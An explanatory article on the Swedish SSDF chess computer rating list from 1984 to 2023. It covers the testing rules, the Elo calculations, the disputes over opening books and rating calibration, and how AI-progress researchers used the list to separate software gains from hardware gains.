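# The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rating list since 1984

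## How the list began and how it measured strength

The SSDF rating list ranked chess computers and chess programs by playing strength. Volunteers from Svenska schackdatorföreningen (SSDF), the Swedish Chess Computer Association, played the machines against one another at home, at the slow pace of human tournaments, and from 1984 they published a rating for each. By February 2019 the list was based on 148,673 games by 377 entries, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2019-02* (Sandin and Haworth, 2019). An entry is a chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves) on a specific computer, so one engine can have several entries. The list ended on 31 December 2023, according to Wikipedia.

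People who study the pace of progress in artificial intelligence later used the list because it tracks a single skill over almost forty years and states the hardware used for each rating. How reliable it is for that purpose depends first on how SSDF produced the ratings.

The idea for the list came from Göran Grottling, a journalist at the newspaper *Göteborgs-Posten*. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page, Johan Enroth had founded a forerunner of the association in 1979 together with a magazine, *PLY*, and for years the magazine had printed results of games between chess computers. In an interview with Mally (1990), *Interview mit dem Interviewer*, Grottling recalled that readers of those results wondered how many points separated machines such as the Prestige and the Mark V, two dedicated chess computers of the day. In 1984 he spent many evenings with paper, pencil and a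 pocket calculator turning the collected scores into ratings, and the Prestige came first. He telephoned the association's president, Thoralf Karlsson, who was delighted, and the list appeared in the next issue. *PLY* became the magazine of the newly founded SSDF that same year, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *PLY* page.

Grottling managed the list until 1990, when Karlsson took over. By then a program by Lars Hjorth did the arithmetic in seconds on an Atari ST. Hjorth was a member who also wrote the software for the Plymate chess computer. Grottling left SSDF in 1997, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Göran Grottling* page, and *PLY* closed a year later. Karlsson stayed on as chairman until 2013, and Lars Sandin succeeded him.

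### What an Elo rating is

The table on Grottling's desk was the work of Arpad Elo, an American physicist and chess official whose rating system the World Chess Federation had adopted in 1970. In Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, the starting point is that a player has good days and bad ones, and that the performances scatter around an average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. From the gap between two players' averages one can then work out how often the stronger will come out ahead. A slightly different curve, the logistic, gives nearly the same answers and is easier to write down:

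E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, and E is the expected score per game, with a win counting 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Solving for D gives the rating gap that corresponds to a score: D = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)). A player who scores 75 percent takes three points for every one conceded, so the gap is 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. Elo's printed table, which he built from the bell curve, gives 189 to 197 points for the same score.

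Predicted results depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list would leave each prediction unchanged. Games between machines therefore cannot determine where the whole list belongs on the human scale, and SSDF had to set that level separately, using several hundred games against human players.

### The testing rules

The fullest statement of the rules is a question-and-answer text from SSDF, which Grottling posted to an internet newsgroup in July 1995. Every game that counted was played at 40 moves in two hours for each side, or three minutes a move on average. Grottling had told Mally that SSDF used this pace because ordinary human Elo ratings are based on games played at it. Each program also needed its own computer. SSDF considered results from a shared machine worthless because neither program could think while the other was to move.

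The normal match was 20 games, with colours alternating. Testers ran each program with the settings given in its manual or recommended by its programmer. They also used its tournament opening book, a stored set of opening moves that the engine plays without calculating. They could stop a game before mate once the outcome was beyond doubt, but SSDF did not accept the early draws that grandmasters sometimes agree. Gunnar Blomstrand, one of the busier testers, generally played on until one side's own evaluation had fallen to −10. If two machines repeated an earlier game, the repeat also counted.

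SSDF wanted each new entry to play many kinds of opponents, including old programs. It reasoned that a programmer could prepare against current competitors but hardly against software "hiding in the closets of SSDF's members". Testers were supposed to avoid pairings more than 400 rating points apart because they were uninformative. Otherwise, pairings depended on what the testers owned or could borrow.

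Only members could submit results, and nobody with a commercial interest in computer chess could test. Karlsson telephoned the testers every few weeks to collect scores and plan matches. The checks were informal: testers kept written records, and several people usually tested the same machine, so consistently odd results would stand out. Grottling told Mally of one case in which these checks failed. A tester owned the only example of a certain computer in Sweden, and its rating kept climbing. With nothing to compare the results against, SSDF could not tell whether they were lucky or invented. It eventually dropped the tester, and the computer disappeared from the list. Grottling still did not know whether the scores had been genuine.

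By the end of 1994, SSDF had played well over 40,000 games in eleven years. 132 people had taken part, each contributing between one and 5,770 games. Grottling estimated in 1990 that about ten devoted testers did at least 90 percent of the work. The most active tester of 1994 played more than 700 games that year, usually three at a time on six computers.

Automatic play began in November 1994, when Christian Donninger of Vienna supplied a way to run two PCs against each other unattended. This sharply raised the testing capacity for PC programs, but dedicated chess computers still needed a person to move the pieces. The rules changed little. *SSDF* (2012), a summary on a chess blog, still lists a time control of 40 moves in two hours, followed by 20 moves an hour, with each program running on a separate computer and using its own opening book.

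### How much luck a rating contains

The SSDF printed a margin of error beside each rating. Genius 3.0 on a 90 MHz Pentium, for instance, was rated 2440 with margins of +54 and −49, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of 2391 to 2494.

If two equal machines play 40 games without a draw, each game scores 1 or 0 with equal chance, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score over 40 games has a standard deviation of 0.5/√40, or 0.079, so 95 percent of such matches end within 1.96 standard deviations of an even score, between about 34.5 and 65.5 percent. Under Elo's formula, a 65.5 percent score corresponds to a lead of 111 points. Draws narrow the range because each one scores 0.5, the expected score between equals.

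| Games | 95 percent margin, no draws | 95 percent margin, 30 percent draws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±163 | ±134 |
| 40 | ±111 | ±92 |
| 100 | ±69 | ±57 |
| 400 | ±34 | ±29 |
| 1,000 | ±22 | ±18 |

The margins SSDF published are close to those in the column without draws. Mephisto Gideon had +37 and −35 after 393 games. In Sandin and Haworth's 2019 list, the engine Spike 1.4 has ±15 after 1,951 games, and the calculation without draws also gives 15. The published margins therefore probably overstated the effect of chance where draws were common.

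SSDF exaggerated in its 1995 text when it warned that two equal machines "may well get a result of 28-12" in one series and 12–28 in the next. Without draws, a 40-game match between equals ends 28–12 or worse, in either direction, about once in 60 tries. If 30 percent of games are drawn, it happens closer to once in 300. The chance of one such result followed by an equally large one in the other direction is about one in 7,000, even without draws. The warning fits SSDF's usual 20-game match much better. Equal machines finish 14–6, the same percentage, about once in nine matches of that length, and that score suggests a rating gap of 147 points. The 41,088 games on the first list of 1995 would fill about 2,000 such matches, so the testers must have seen many 14–6 results between equals.

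The best-known miss was the Mephisto Polgar, a dedicated computer that entered the list in 1989 at 2057 ±57 after 94 games. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973 ±17, 84 points lower and well below the first range's lower limit of 2000. SSDF considered this an ordinary result of using 95 percent margins, because about three computers on a list of 60 will lie outside their margins, and nobody knows which. Grottling told Mally that he had warned readers at the time that the first results were too good to be true.

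Luck may explain less of the Polgar's fall in rating than SSDF supposed. The first margin was narrow for 94 games, since the calculation without draws gives about ±71. More importantly, the Chessprogramming wiki records that SSDF lowered its whole list by about 70 points in 1989. If that happened after the Polgar first appeared on the list, the adjustment caused most of the fall, leaving a drift of perhaps 15 points. However, Grottling made the adjustment himself, and in 1990 he still called the Polgar a textbook case of a computer outside its margin.

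All of these figures assume that games are independent, and SSDF's practice of counting repeated games weakens that assumption. SSDF argued that a program is as likely to repeat a win as a loss. If nobody prepared the repeated wins in advance, this means that counting repeats favours no program, but the repeats still add no information. A 20-game match made up of ten different games, each played twice, provides only as much information as ten games, so the true margin of error is 1.4 times as wide as the calculated one.

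Moritz Berger, a computer-chess enthusiast, argued this point in *Fritz 4 and the SSDF* (Berger 1996) and raised other problems that no margin of error covers. Two PCs with the same processor could differ greatly in memory and circuit board. He estimated that a machine listed as a 90 MHz Pentium might perform like anything from a 66 MHz to a 120 MHz one. SSDF had conceded the year before that it could not enforce a hardware standard. The programs also faced different kinds of opponents. Fritz 4 had played almost nothing but dedicated chess computers, while Genius 4 had played seven or eight of its own predecessors. Berger did not think the list useless, since he expected most such errors to cancel over many games and many testers. That is fair for the hardware, which varied more or less at random, but errors from an uneven choice of opponents may not cancel.

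### From score to rating

SSDF's program calculated a machine's rating from the average rating of its opponents and its percentage score against them. It looked up the rating difference that corresponds to the score and added it to the average. In the 2019 list, for example, the Mephisto Polgar had scored 40 percent against opponents averaging 1942. A 40 percent score corresponds to a difference of −70, which gives 1872. The list has 1874 because the percentage is rounded. A machine needed at least 100 games to appear on the list. When SSDF removed a machine from the printed list to save space, it kept the machine's games in the calculation, and it credited those old results with keeping the ratings stable.

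Averaging the opponents' ratings is a shortcut that can distort a program's rating, because the curve that links rating gaps to scores is not a straight line. For example, a program with a true strength of 2400 might play half its games against opponents rated 2000 and half against opponents rated 2400. It should score 90.9 percent against the first group and 50 percent against the second, or 70.5 percent overall. The average opponent is rated 2200, and 70.5 percent corresponds to a lead of 151 points, so the program would be rated 2351, which is 49 points below its true strength.

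The error raises a weak machine's rating instead of lowering it. A program with a true rating of 2000 would be rated 2049 against the same opponents, so a real gap of 400 points shrinks to about 300. The errors cancel when a machine's opponents are spread evenly above and below it, but not for machines at the top and bottom of a list, whose opponents are mostly weaker or mostly stronger.

Elo knew of the problem. In his book, he calls the shortcut tolerable when the opponents' ratings span no more than about 600 points. For wider fields, he prescribes finding the rating at which the expected total score, summed over the individual opponents, equals the actual one. SSDF's rule against pairings more than 400 points apart helped, but it still allowed a field 800 points wide.

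The shortcut made less difference in practice than in the example. Stockfish 9, running on the fastest test computer, led the 2019 list of Sandin and Haworth. It scored 477 points from 642 games against opponents with an average rating of 3308. The shortcut gives it a rating of 3492, two points below the printed 3494. Elo's longer method, with the opponents' printed ratings held fixed, gives about 3510.

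SSDF was puzzled that the list seemed to be "squeezed" as more games came in, with the gap between top and bottom shrinking. The 1995 text tentatively attributes this to a deficiency in Elo's system but gives no mechanism. The averaging shortcut may partly explain it, since it would shrink the gap if machines met a wider range of opponents as they played more games. That link is an inference, and nobody at SSDF appears to have tested it.

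Luck would have the same effect. When a list ranks machines by a noisy measurement, those that enter near the top have more often than not been lucky in their first games, and their ratings tend to fall as they play more. SSDF's figures fit this pattern. Of 28 programs that had joined since the autumn of 1991, half had gained points by early 1994 and half had lost them, and most of those that lost points were among the highest rated. SSDF attributed this to pure chance.

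### The quarrel over opening books

The fiercest complaints were about "killer books", opening books that a programmer had tuned to beat particular rivals. They work because an engine without a learning function tends to repeat its moves. If a rival always makes the same mistake on move 11 of some line, a programmer can store the refutation in the book and have the engine steer for that position and win repeatedly. SSDF counted all of these repeated games under its rules.

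In 1990 Grottling was not worried about opening books tuned against particular computers. He told Mally that a line that worked against one computer could fail against the next two, and that nobody had time to tune a book against 40 different machines. By 1995 SSDF sounded slightly more concerned. It disliked such books but did not think disqualification would help, because it would only bring protests from the other side. Its answer was still to play each program against as many different opponents as possible.

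The next year Ed Schröder, who wrote the program Rebel, tested how much preparation mattered in *The MCHESS5 computer killer book* (Schröder, 1996). Marty Hirsch, who wrote MChess 5, had argued that it mattered only somewhat, because an SSDF rating rests on hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder thought it was worth at least 100 points. He ran MChess 5 against three leading programs on two identical Pentiums, using SSDF's time control and counting repeated games as SSDF did. MChess won 7.5–2.5 against Genius 3, 13–1 against Rebel 6 and 19–0 against Hiarcs 3. Often the game was decided before MChess had calculated a move. In six of the 19 games against Hiarcs, it left its book at move 35, already more than seven pawns ahead by its own evaluation.

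Schröder was a competitor and ran the matches himself, but SSDF's results suggest the same thing. Mark Uniacke, the author of Hiarcs, cited them in his reply. MChess 5 beat Hiarcs 3 by 16.5–3.5, then lost 6.5–13.5 to Hiarcs 4, which had a larger and more varied opening book. Converted to ratings, these scores put Hiarcs 4 almost 400 points above Hiarcs 3. The 2019 list has them 17 points apart on the same processor. Luck in 20-game matches cannot plausibly explain a discrepancy that large.

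Hirsch's point about dilution has some merit, but killer lines may still have raised MChess's overall rating by about 40 points. Uniacke counted at least seven 20-game SSDF matches that killer lines had affected. MChess 5 on the 90 MHz Pentium eventually played 769 games and scored 63 percent. The 40-point estimate assumes that all seven matches were among those games and that the book raised the score in them by 30 percentage points, which is a guess, though a moderate one beside Schröder's results. The same matches would have counted for more in the early lists, which included fewer games. Even 40 points mattered commercially, because by Schröder's figures that was the gap between first place and ninth.

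Other participants in the thread wanted SSDF to switch the books off and start games from preset positions. Chris Whittington, another programmer, thought it would be simpler for programs to learn by dropping any line in which they had lost. SSDF kept its rule, and each program continued to play from its own book.

The argument resumed over Fritz 5, which topped the list in February 1998. In *The Fritz 5 scandal* (Weiner, 1998), Ossi Weiner, a rival vendor, charged that Fritz's publisher, ChessBase, had supplied SSDF with a private device for automatic play and an add-on opening book, the Powerbook, and that this version would not run without special books and at least 64 megabytes of memory. He estimated the benefit at 80 to 100 points from a comparison with 134 games played by hand. That estimate is weak, because 134 games alone carry a margin of error of about 60 points and the opponents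 may well have differed. But if Weiner had the facts right, SSDF had rated a package that no customer could buy, whatever the size of the benefit. The 2019 list still shows the entry as "Fritz 5 PB29%", where "PB" apparently stands for Powerbook.

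## Ratings, hardware and a shifting scale, 1984 to 2023

The Novag Super Constellation, a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, led the list at the end of 1984 with a rating of 1631. Fritz 5, on a PC with a 200 MHz Pentium, led at the end of 1998 with 2460. Lc0, which evaluates positions with a large neural network running on a graphics card, led at the end of 2023 with 3586. The last column of the table gives the average yearly gain since the row above.

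| Year-end | Leader | Computer | Rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 6502, 4 MHz | 1631 | |
| 1987 | Mephisto Dallas | 68020, 14 MHz | 1923 | 97 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 68030, 36 MHz | 2138 | 72 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5.0 | Pentium, 90 MHz | 2306 | 34 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | K6-2, 450 MHz | 2607 | 60 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | Athlon, 1200 MHz | 2935 | 47 |
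| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3238 | 303 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3241 | 1 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 3366 | 42 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | Ryzen 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 3573 | 52 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | GeForce 3060 Ti graphics card | 3586 | 4 |

The widely circulated table of year-end leaders lists the final rating of 3586 under Lc0 0.26.3, but *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) ranks a newer version, 0.29.0, first.

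The top rating rose by 1,942 points from 1984 to 2020, an average of 54 a year, but by only 13 in the next three years. It rose fastest at the start, by about 85 points a year until 1990, and then by 47 a year until 2007. It jumped in 2008, when SSDF also changed its hardware, and then hardly moved for five years. Between 2013 and 2020 it climbed 332 points.

### The test computers

After 2000 SSDF changed its standard computer much less often. The year-end leaders of 1995 to 2000 ran on three different processors, each for two years. SSDF then used the 1200 MHz Athlon for seven years and the four-core Q6600 for nine. In 2017 it moved to its last standard PC, which had an eight-core Ryzen 7 1800X and 16 GB of memory. According to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020), this machine also had endgame tables, which store the correct result of every position with up to six pieces.

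A new program tested on a new computer gains rating points from both, and SSDF sometimes tried to separate the two effects. Karlsson (2002) did so for Rebel Century 4.0, which had a rating of 2675 on the Athlon. SSDF had rated its predecessor, Century 3.0, on the K6-2. Karlsson added 72 points to the older rating to allow for the faster computer, bringing it to about 2590, and credited the remaining 85 points to the program.

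The change from the Q6600 to the 1800X seems to have raised programs' ratings by between 13 and 79 points. In *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2019-12-10* (2019), Komodo 12.3 is 13 points stronger on the newer processor and Stockfish 9 is 37 points stronger. In the last list, Arasan 23.4 gains 79 points from the same change and Chiron 5.01 gains 30. These figures are uncertain because, in the individual matches that Sandin published for new PC entries in 2022 and 2023, programs played only opponents on the same processor. The rating gap between the two groups therefore depends on other matches, probably older ones, between programs on different processors.

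Lc0's hardware is even harder to compare. Its machine had the usual 1800X but used only two of the processor's threads, because most of the computation ran on the graphics card. When a reader asked how the two kinds of machine compared in speed, Sandin (2023) replied in *SSDF Rating List 23-05-24* that the comparison was difficult because the programs used entirely different techniques. In a game then in progress, Lc0 was searching 169,000 positions a second, while its opponent, Booot 7.1, was searching 14.1 million.

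### Seven cuts in the level

The Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* page records seven occasions when SSDF lowered the whole list to keep it in line with human ratings. The reductions were 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, 17 to 22 in 1986, about 3 in 1987, about 18 in 1988 and about 70 in 1989. In 2000 SSDF took off another 100 because the top ratings were too high compared with human players' ratings.

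Grottling gave Mally two possible reasons for the cuts of the 1980s. SSDF might have set the level too high in 1984, or players might since have grown used to facing computers, so that the same machine could no longer earn as high a rating against them. Grottling called the second possibility the "time effect". If it was real, the lower ratings correctly reflected a decline in how unchanged machines performed against people. SSDF reviewed the level every autumn, and in 1990 Grottling expected the next review to bring the first increase, of about 10 points.

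Joining the ratings as SSDF first printed them into one series understates progress, because each cut lowered later ratings but left those already printed unchanged. The top rating in the table rises by 507 points between 1984 and 1990. Without the cuts of 1985 to 1989, the Super Constellation's rating would be about 180 points higher, and the gain would be about 327. Over the whole period to 2023, a series of first-printed ratings would omit about 280 of the 1,955 points gained because of the seven cuts.

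The table avoids this error because whoever compiled it used ratings on the later scale for the early years. Genius 3.0 was rated 2440 on a 90 MHz Pentium in early 1995, yet the table gives that year's final leader, on the same processor, only 2306. The cut made in 2000 accounts for 100 of the 134 points. The Mephisto Polgar allows a cleaner comparison because the same machine is in both lists. It was rated 1973 in SSDF's 1995 text and 1874 in 2019. The full table also shows no drop in 2000. Chess Tiger 12 leads at the end of 1999 with 2594 and Fritz 6 a year later with 2607, both on the K6-2.

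The 1980s ratings are also on the later scale. Mally's interview gives the Mephisto Dallas a rating of 1994 points in 1990, after SSDF had cut its ratings in 1988 and 1989. Adding those cuts back suggests that SSDF originally printed a rating near 2080 for the end of 1987, compared with 1923 in the table.

From 2008 at the latest, the table seems to use the ratings that SSDF printed at the time. For example, Deep Rybka 3 leads for three consecutive years with ratings of 3238, 3232 and 3227.

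Grottling recalled that the Prestige led the first list, but the table lists the Super Constellation as the leader for 1984. Both may be correct, since the table shows the leader at the end of the year and the first list may have come out earlier. A later recalculation could also have changed the order.

### The dispute over the human scale

Grottling regarded games between computers as a substitute for games against people, because SSDF could not arrange enough of the latter. He told Mally that he would disown the list if he became convinced that the computers' results against one another had no bearing on how they played against humans. SSDF kept trying to arrange human opponents, but more and more players objected to computers in their tournaments.

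SSDF collected few results against humans. Grottling mentioned ratings based on nine or 15 games. He thought the human results agreed fairly well with the list, allowing for their uncertainty. But for an even score without draws, the margin is about ±270 points with nine games and ±190 with 15, so the results would also have agreed with many other scales.

Several critics thought play between computers exaggerated the rating differences between them. Irazoqui, a former editor of the magazine *Computer Chess Reports*, believed it doubled them, so that a real gap of 100 points would appear as 200. Larry Kaufman, who edited the magazine in 1990, put the factor at 1.25. Grottling found nothing in SSDF's results to support Irazoqui's claim. He thought there might be an effect, but a smaller one than Kaufman estimated.

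Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, proposed that programs improving along a single line would end up further apart than players who improve in different ways. Chess programs had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books, and much the same weaknesses, above all in strategy, whereas people differ from one another in more respects. Tomic compared improvement to taking steps on a grid. Two steps in the same direction take a program two units from its start, but one step in each of two perpendicular directions takes it only √2, or 1.41, units away. Averaging the possible cases gave a distance of 1.80 units with two directions available and 1.71 with three.

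Tomic's averages count each mixed pair of steps once, although the steps can come in either order. Counting both orders gives averages of 1.71 and 1.61, which makes the effect slightly stronger. The analogy makes the stretching plausible but gives no measure of its size, because nobody knows how many independent kinds of chess skill there are or how programs and people are spread across them.

Tomic wanted SSDF to replace the 400 in Elo's formula with a smaller number, perhaps 200 to 300, for games between computers. This would divide the rating gaps between computers by 1.33 to 2. SSDF could choose the number by fitting it to known results against people at both ends of the list. Kaufman's factor would reduce the gain from 1984 to 2023 from 1,955 points to 1,564, and Irazoqui's would reduce it to 978. But both men were judging machines from around 1990, and their factors may not hold for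 later engines.

SSDF instead took 100 points off every rating in August 2000. If Tomic was right that the strongest programs were rated too high and the weakest too low, the cut made ratings at the top more accurate and those at the bottom less accurate. It also left the gaps between ratings unchanged, so it did not reduce the stretching.

The starting point of the record may be too low for a different reason. Novag's machines were reputed to do better against people than against other computers. Grottling suspected that Novag's publicity department had invented this reputation, and he saw no sign of such a difference in the later models. He accepted the claim for the Super Constellation, because the makers of later computers had apparently tested their machines against that model. If so, its rating of 1631 is too low as a measure of its play against people, and any gain measured from it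 is somewhat too large on the human scale.

After 2000 the top ratings rose far above the range that had been checked against human games. The wiki records no later adjustment, and the leader in 2000 was rated about 2600. SSDF's higher ratings come from a chain of games in which each generation of engines played the one before, so any stretching has built up over almost 1,000 points. Taken literally, Lc0's 3586 means that a grandmaster rated 2800 would score about one point in 93 games. No recent games against grandmasters support that prediction. Pohl (2026), who runs another engine rating list, calls his figures "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks superhuman engines cannot be given realistic human ratings. Lc0's rating is still useful for predicting its results against other engines.

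### The flattening after 2020

Part of the flattening comes from comparing ratings on different lists. Stockfish 12 led at the end of 2020 with 3573, but its rating had fallen to 3547 by the last list. That put it 39 points behind Lc0, whereas its 2020 rating would have put it 13 points behind. Stockfish 10 lost 27 points between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023.

Some ratings fell even when an engine played no new games. *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31* (Sandin, 2022) lists Stockfish 13 at 3574. A year later its rating was 3569, based on the same 480 games, because the average rating of its opponents had dropped. The Mephisto London, a dedicated computer far down the list, stayed at 2195. A general level adjustment would have moved both ratings, so the pattern looks more like the squeezing that had puzzled SSDF in 1995.

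Chance also affects the comparison. Lc0 0.29.0 entered the list in May 2023 at 3610, the first rating above 3600, after 287 games. After 600 games, its rating had dropped to 3586. If SSDF had stopped testing it in May, the gain since 2020 would have looked like 37 points instead of 13.

Even on a single list, the recent gains barely exceed the published margins of error or fall within them. Lc0's lead of 39 points over Stockfish 12 has a margin of about ±38. Stockfish 16, which had played only 200 games, was 35 points ahead of Stockfish 12 on the same processor, with a margin of ±55. If most games at this level end in draws, the true margins are narrower, perhaps little more than half as wide, so both gains are probably real.

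Draws also shrink the gains themselves, and are probably the main reason for the flattening. Each draw pulls the score towards 50 percent and the rating gap towards zero. Pohl (2023), in *SPCC*, gave the example of the engine Berserk, which had won 2,276 of 15,000 games on his own list, lost 1,298 and drawn 11,426. Its overall score of 53.3 percent corresponds to a 23-point lead over its opponents. In decisive games alone it scored 64 percent, which would correspond to a 98-point lead.

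SSDF's matches at the top were just as close. Stockfish 15 and Stockfish 12 drew their 40-game match 20–20. Stockfish 16 also drew 20–20 with both Lc0 and Dragon Komodo 3.3, though it beat the much older Stockfish 8 by 28–12.

Pohl closed his list in September 2023 because balanced openings no longer worked with such strong engines. He switched to openings that give one side an advantage, which makes a decisive result more likely. SSDF continued to give each engine an opening book. Jouni Uski, a reader of the December 2022 list, complained that it had become "more like book test", since Stockfish, Komodo and Lc0 each used a different book. The first six entries were only nine points apart, so the choice of book could easily have decided their order.

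A shortage of tests explains less. SSDF added 2,872 games in 2023, compared with about 3,800 a year between 2002 and 2019, but it still tested every major Stockfish version from 12 to 16. Fewer games make a rating less certain, but not systematically lower. Ageing hardware is not a sufficient explanation either. The 1800X became the standard in 2017, and the top rating on it rose by 167 points by 2020. A faster computer might still have raised the top rating somewhat. Vincent Lejeune, another reader, pointed out in January 2024 that a newer Ryzen was about four times as fast.

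Ratings may also have a real limit, because two engines that never lose would draw every game, and improving either one could not change the score. Other results suggest that engines had not reached this point in 2023. Chessengeria's *Mac Chess Engines Rating List* (2024) has Stockfish 14.1 at 3768, Stockfish 16 at 3797 and Stockfish 16.1 at 3846, though the gain of 78 points is approximate because the versions did not all face the same opponents. SSDF's own list had also stalled before, from 2008 to 2013, and the leaders then gained 125 points in three years on the same Q6600.

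### The last list and the surviving data

The list is usually said to have ended on 31 December 2023, the date on its last edition. Sandin posted that edition on 4 January 2024, with totals of 164,540 games and 440 computers. He did not announce a closure, and wrote that it would be exciting to see how the top ratings changed as the leading programs played more games. It is unclear why SSDF published no further list.

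By then SSDF had lost two people who had looked after its records. Tony Hedlund, who had kept the database of test games since 1997, died in November 2019. Sandin's *In memory of Tony Hedlund* describes him as an integral part of the association for more than 30 years. In January 2022 SSDF dedicated a list to the memory of Guy Haworth, who had prepared the 2019 journal edition with Sandin. The association went on testing for almost two years after that, so neither death by itself explains why the testing ended.

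Much of the data survives in CentAUR, the research archive of the University of Reading. The archive has the match results for both the complete December 2020 list and the 50 entries that SSDF selected for print, according to *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12*. Researchers could use these results to recalculate the ratings by Elo's longer method instead of SSDF's shortcut. SSDF also offered the games for download in the ChessBase format and in PGN, a standard text format. The wiki's *SSDF* page links to many of the lists published between 1994 and January 2022, with their original ratings.

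## Estimating software's share from the list, 2011 to 2020

Researchers who wanted to know how fast AI might improve turned to chess because few other tasks had decades of measured results. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), a survey of how algorithms had improved in chess and five other areas. Grace reasoned that once the smartest minds are software, they may improve as quickly as their algorithms do, so the history of algorithms might indicate the speed of an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems. Sudden jumps also mattered, because a developer who made one might gain a permanent lead over competitors.

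MIRI wanted to isolate algorithmic progress, which MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines as better performance on a fixed amount of computing hardware. SSDF's leaders ran on ever faster computers, so their ratings combined better programs with better machines. Grace separated the two by subtraction:

software progress = total Elo gain − (doublings of speed × points per doubling)

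Grace found that the top SSDF rating rose fairly smoothly between 1985 and 2007, by about 50 points a year. The evidence on hardware was "very noisy" but consistent with hardware causing roughly half of the gain. She did not give a single calculation for chess. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cited her results as evidence that software and hardware can contribute on a similar scale, but noted that most of the estimates required a lot of judgment. *Trends in algorithmic progress*, published by AI Impacts, a research project Grace went on to lead, repeats "with low confidence" her overall finding that software gains were 50 to 100 percent as large as hardware gains, or a third to a half of the total.

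Grace also warned that the best-known problems may be those with unusually fast progress, and that skills that are easy to measure may improve faster than others because developers aim at the measure. She advised treating many such estimates as optimistic and trusting competitions more than comparisons made in hindsight. SSDF's list doesn't rely on hindsight, since its testers recorded results as the programs came out. But programmers wanted a high place on the list, and some tuned their opening books to get it, which is the kind of targeting Grace warned about.

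### From SSDF to Wikipedia to the charts

The long series in these studies came from Wikipedia's table of year-end leaders. Luke Muehlhauser, who headed MIRI when Grace's report appeared, had used the table in 2011 for a chart of chess strength since the 1960s. He took six SSDF leaders from the table, ranging from Fritz 6.0 to Deep Rybka 3. For earlier machines, including MacHack and Deep Blue, he used Hans Moravec's book *Robot* and a Computer Museum report, so the chart combined SSDF ratings with estimates made in other ways.

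Muehlhauser ended his chart in 2008, at the top of that year's 303-point jump, and left out the flat years that followed, which made the line look straighter. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, called the progress on the chart "strikingly linear" and suggested that it followed from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Each extra move of search depth multiplies the number of positions to examine, so exponential growth in computer speed increases search depth at a steady rate. If each extra move adds the same number of points, ratings rise in a straight line even if programs never improve.

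Grace reprinted Muehlhauser's chart and plotted the Wikipedia table separately. She also included a 2003 graph by Jeff Sonas that apparently used old SSDF data. The agreement among these three is weak confirmation because they share a source. L. Stephen Coles's 1994 estimate of about 40 points a year since 1960 is more independent.

AI Impacts used the table again in *Historic trends in chess AI*, a page published in 2020, which states that the project had not verified the figures. SSDF's cuts to its rating level would have been the main source of error, but they distort the trend little because the early ratings in the table are on the later scale. The two ratings that matter most also match other records. In the 2008 forum thread *SSDF results on a Quad 6600*, Lejeune quotes SSDF's old rating of 2935 for Rybka 2.3.1, and ChessBase's *Rybka Fritz lead on the computer rating lists* gives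 3238 for Deep Rybka 3 on the list of 26 September 2008.

### What a doubling of speed was worth

Most estimates made before 2014 put the gain from doubling a computer's speed at between 60 and 100 points. For the oldest, Ken Thompson held matches between versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in how many levels of moves they searched. Grace, relying on a 1991 book by David Levy and Monty Newborn, reports that each extra level added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above 2000.

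Grottling told Mally that people had long used a figure of 100 points per doubling of speed, based on Belle. Levy and Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper takes six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings. At 200 points per level, that comes to only 77 points per doubling.

SSDF could check the figure because it had tested nine programs at two speeds each. The average gain was 88 points per doubling, although Grottling thought 70 to 80 fitted the list better. In 1995 SSDF put it at about 70 and said this had been equally true ten years earlier, when programs were much weaker. Grace mentioned figures of 60 points for doubling the processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors, which she called forum folklore. For her own estimate, she took the average gain when SSDF changed its hardware in 2008 and subtracted allowances for the extra processor cores and a 64-bit operating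 system. This left only about 0 to 30 points for the doubled processor speed. The result is uncertain because her allowance for each doubling of processors ranged from 30 to 60 points.

Grottling suspected that selective programs, which search only promising moves in depth, gained more from speed than programs that examine every move, but the margins of error were too wide to show it. Even the speed difference between two machines was uncertain, because the Mach IV, a dedicated chess computer, solved some test positions three times as fast as the Mach III but others only 1.8 times as fast.

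### Dividing the gain from 1985 to 2007

The Mephisto Amsterdam, running on a 12 MHz 68000 processor, led the list at the end of 1985 with 1827 points. Rybka 2.3.1, running on a 1200 MHz Athlon, led at the end of 2007 with 2935. The difference is 1108 points, or about 50 a year.

The Athlon's clock was 100 times as fast as the Amsterdam's, but clock speed understates the improvement. Grottling told Mally that the Mephisto Portorose ran about 3.6 times as fast on a 68030 as on a 68020, which was twice as fast as a 68000. That makes the 68030 version about 7.2 times as fast as a 68000, although its 36 MHz clock was only three times as fast as the Amsterdam's. The Athlon's 1200 MHz clock was 33 times as fast again, so the Athlon was about 240 times as fast as the 68000. This is 7.9 doublings, compared with 6.6 for a factor of 100.

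| Points per doubling | Software's share if 100 times as fast | Software's share if 240 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 64% | 57% |
| 70 | 58% | 50% |
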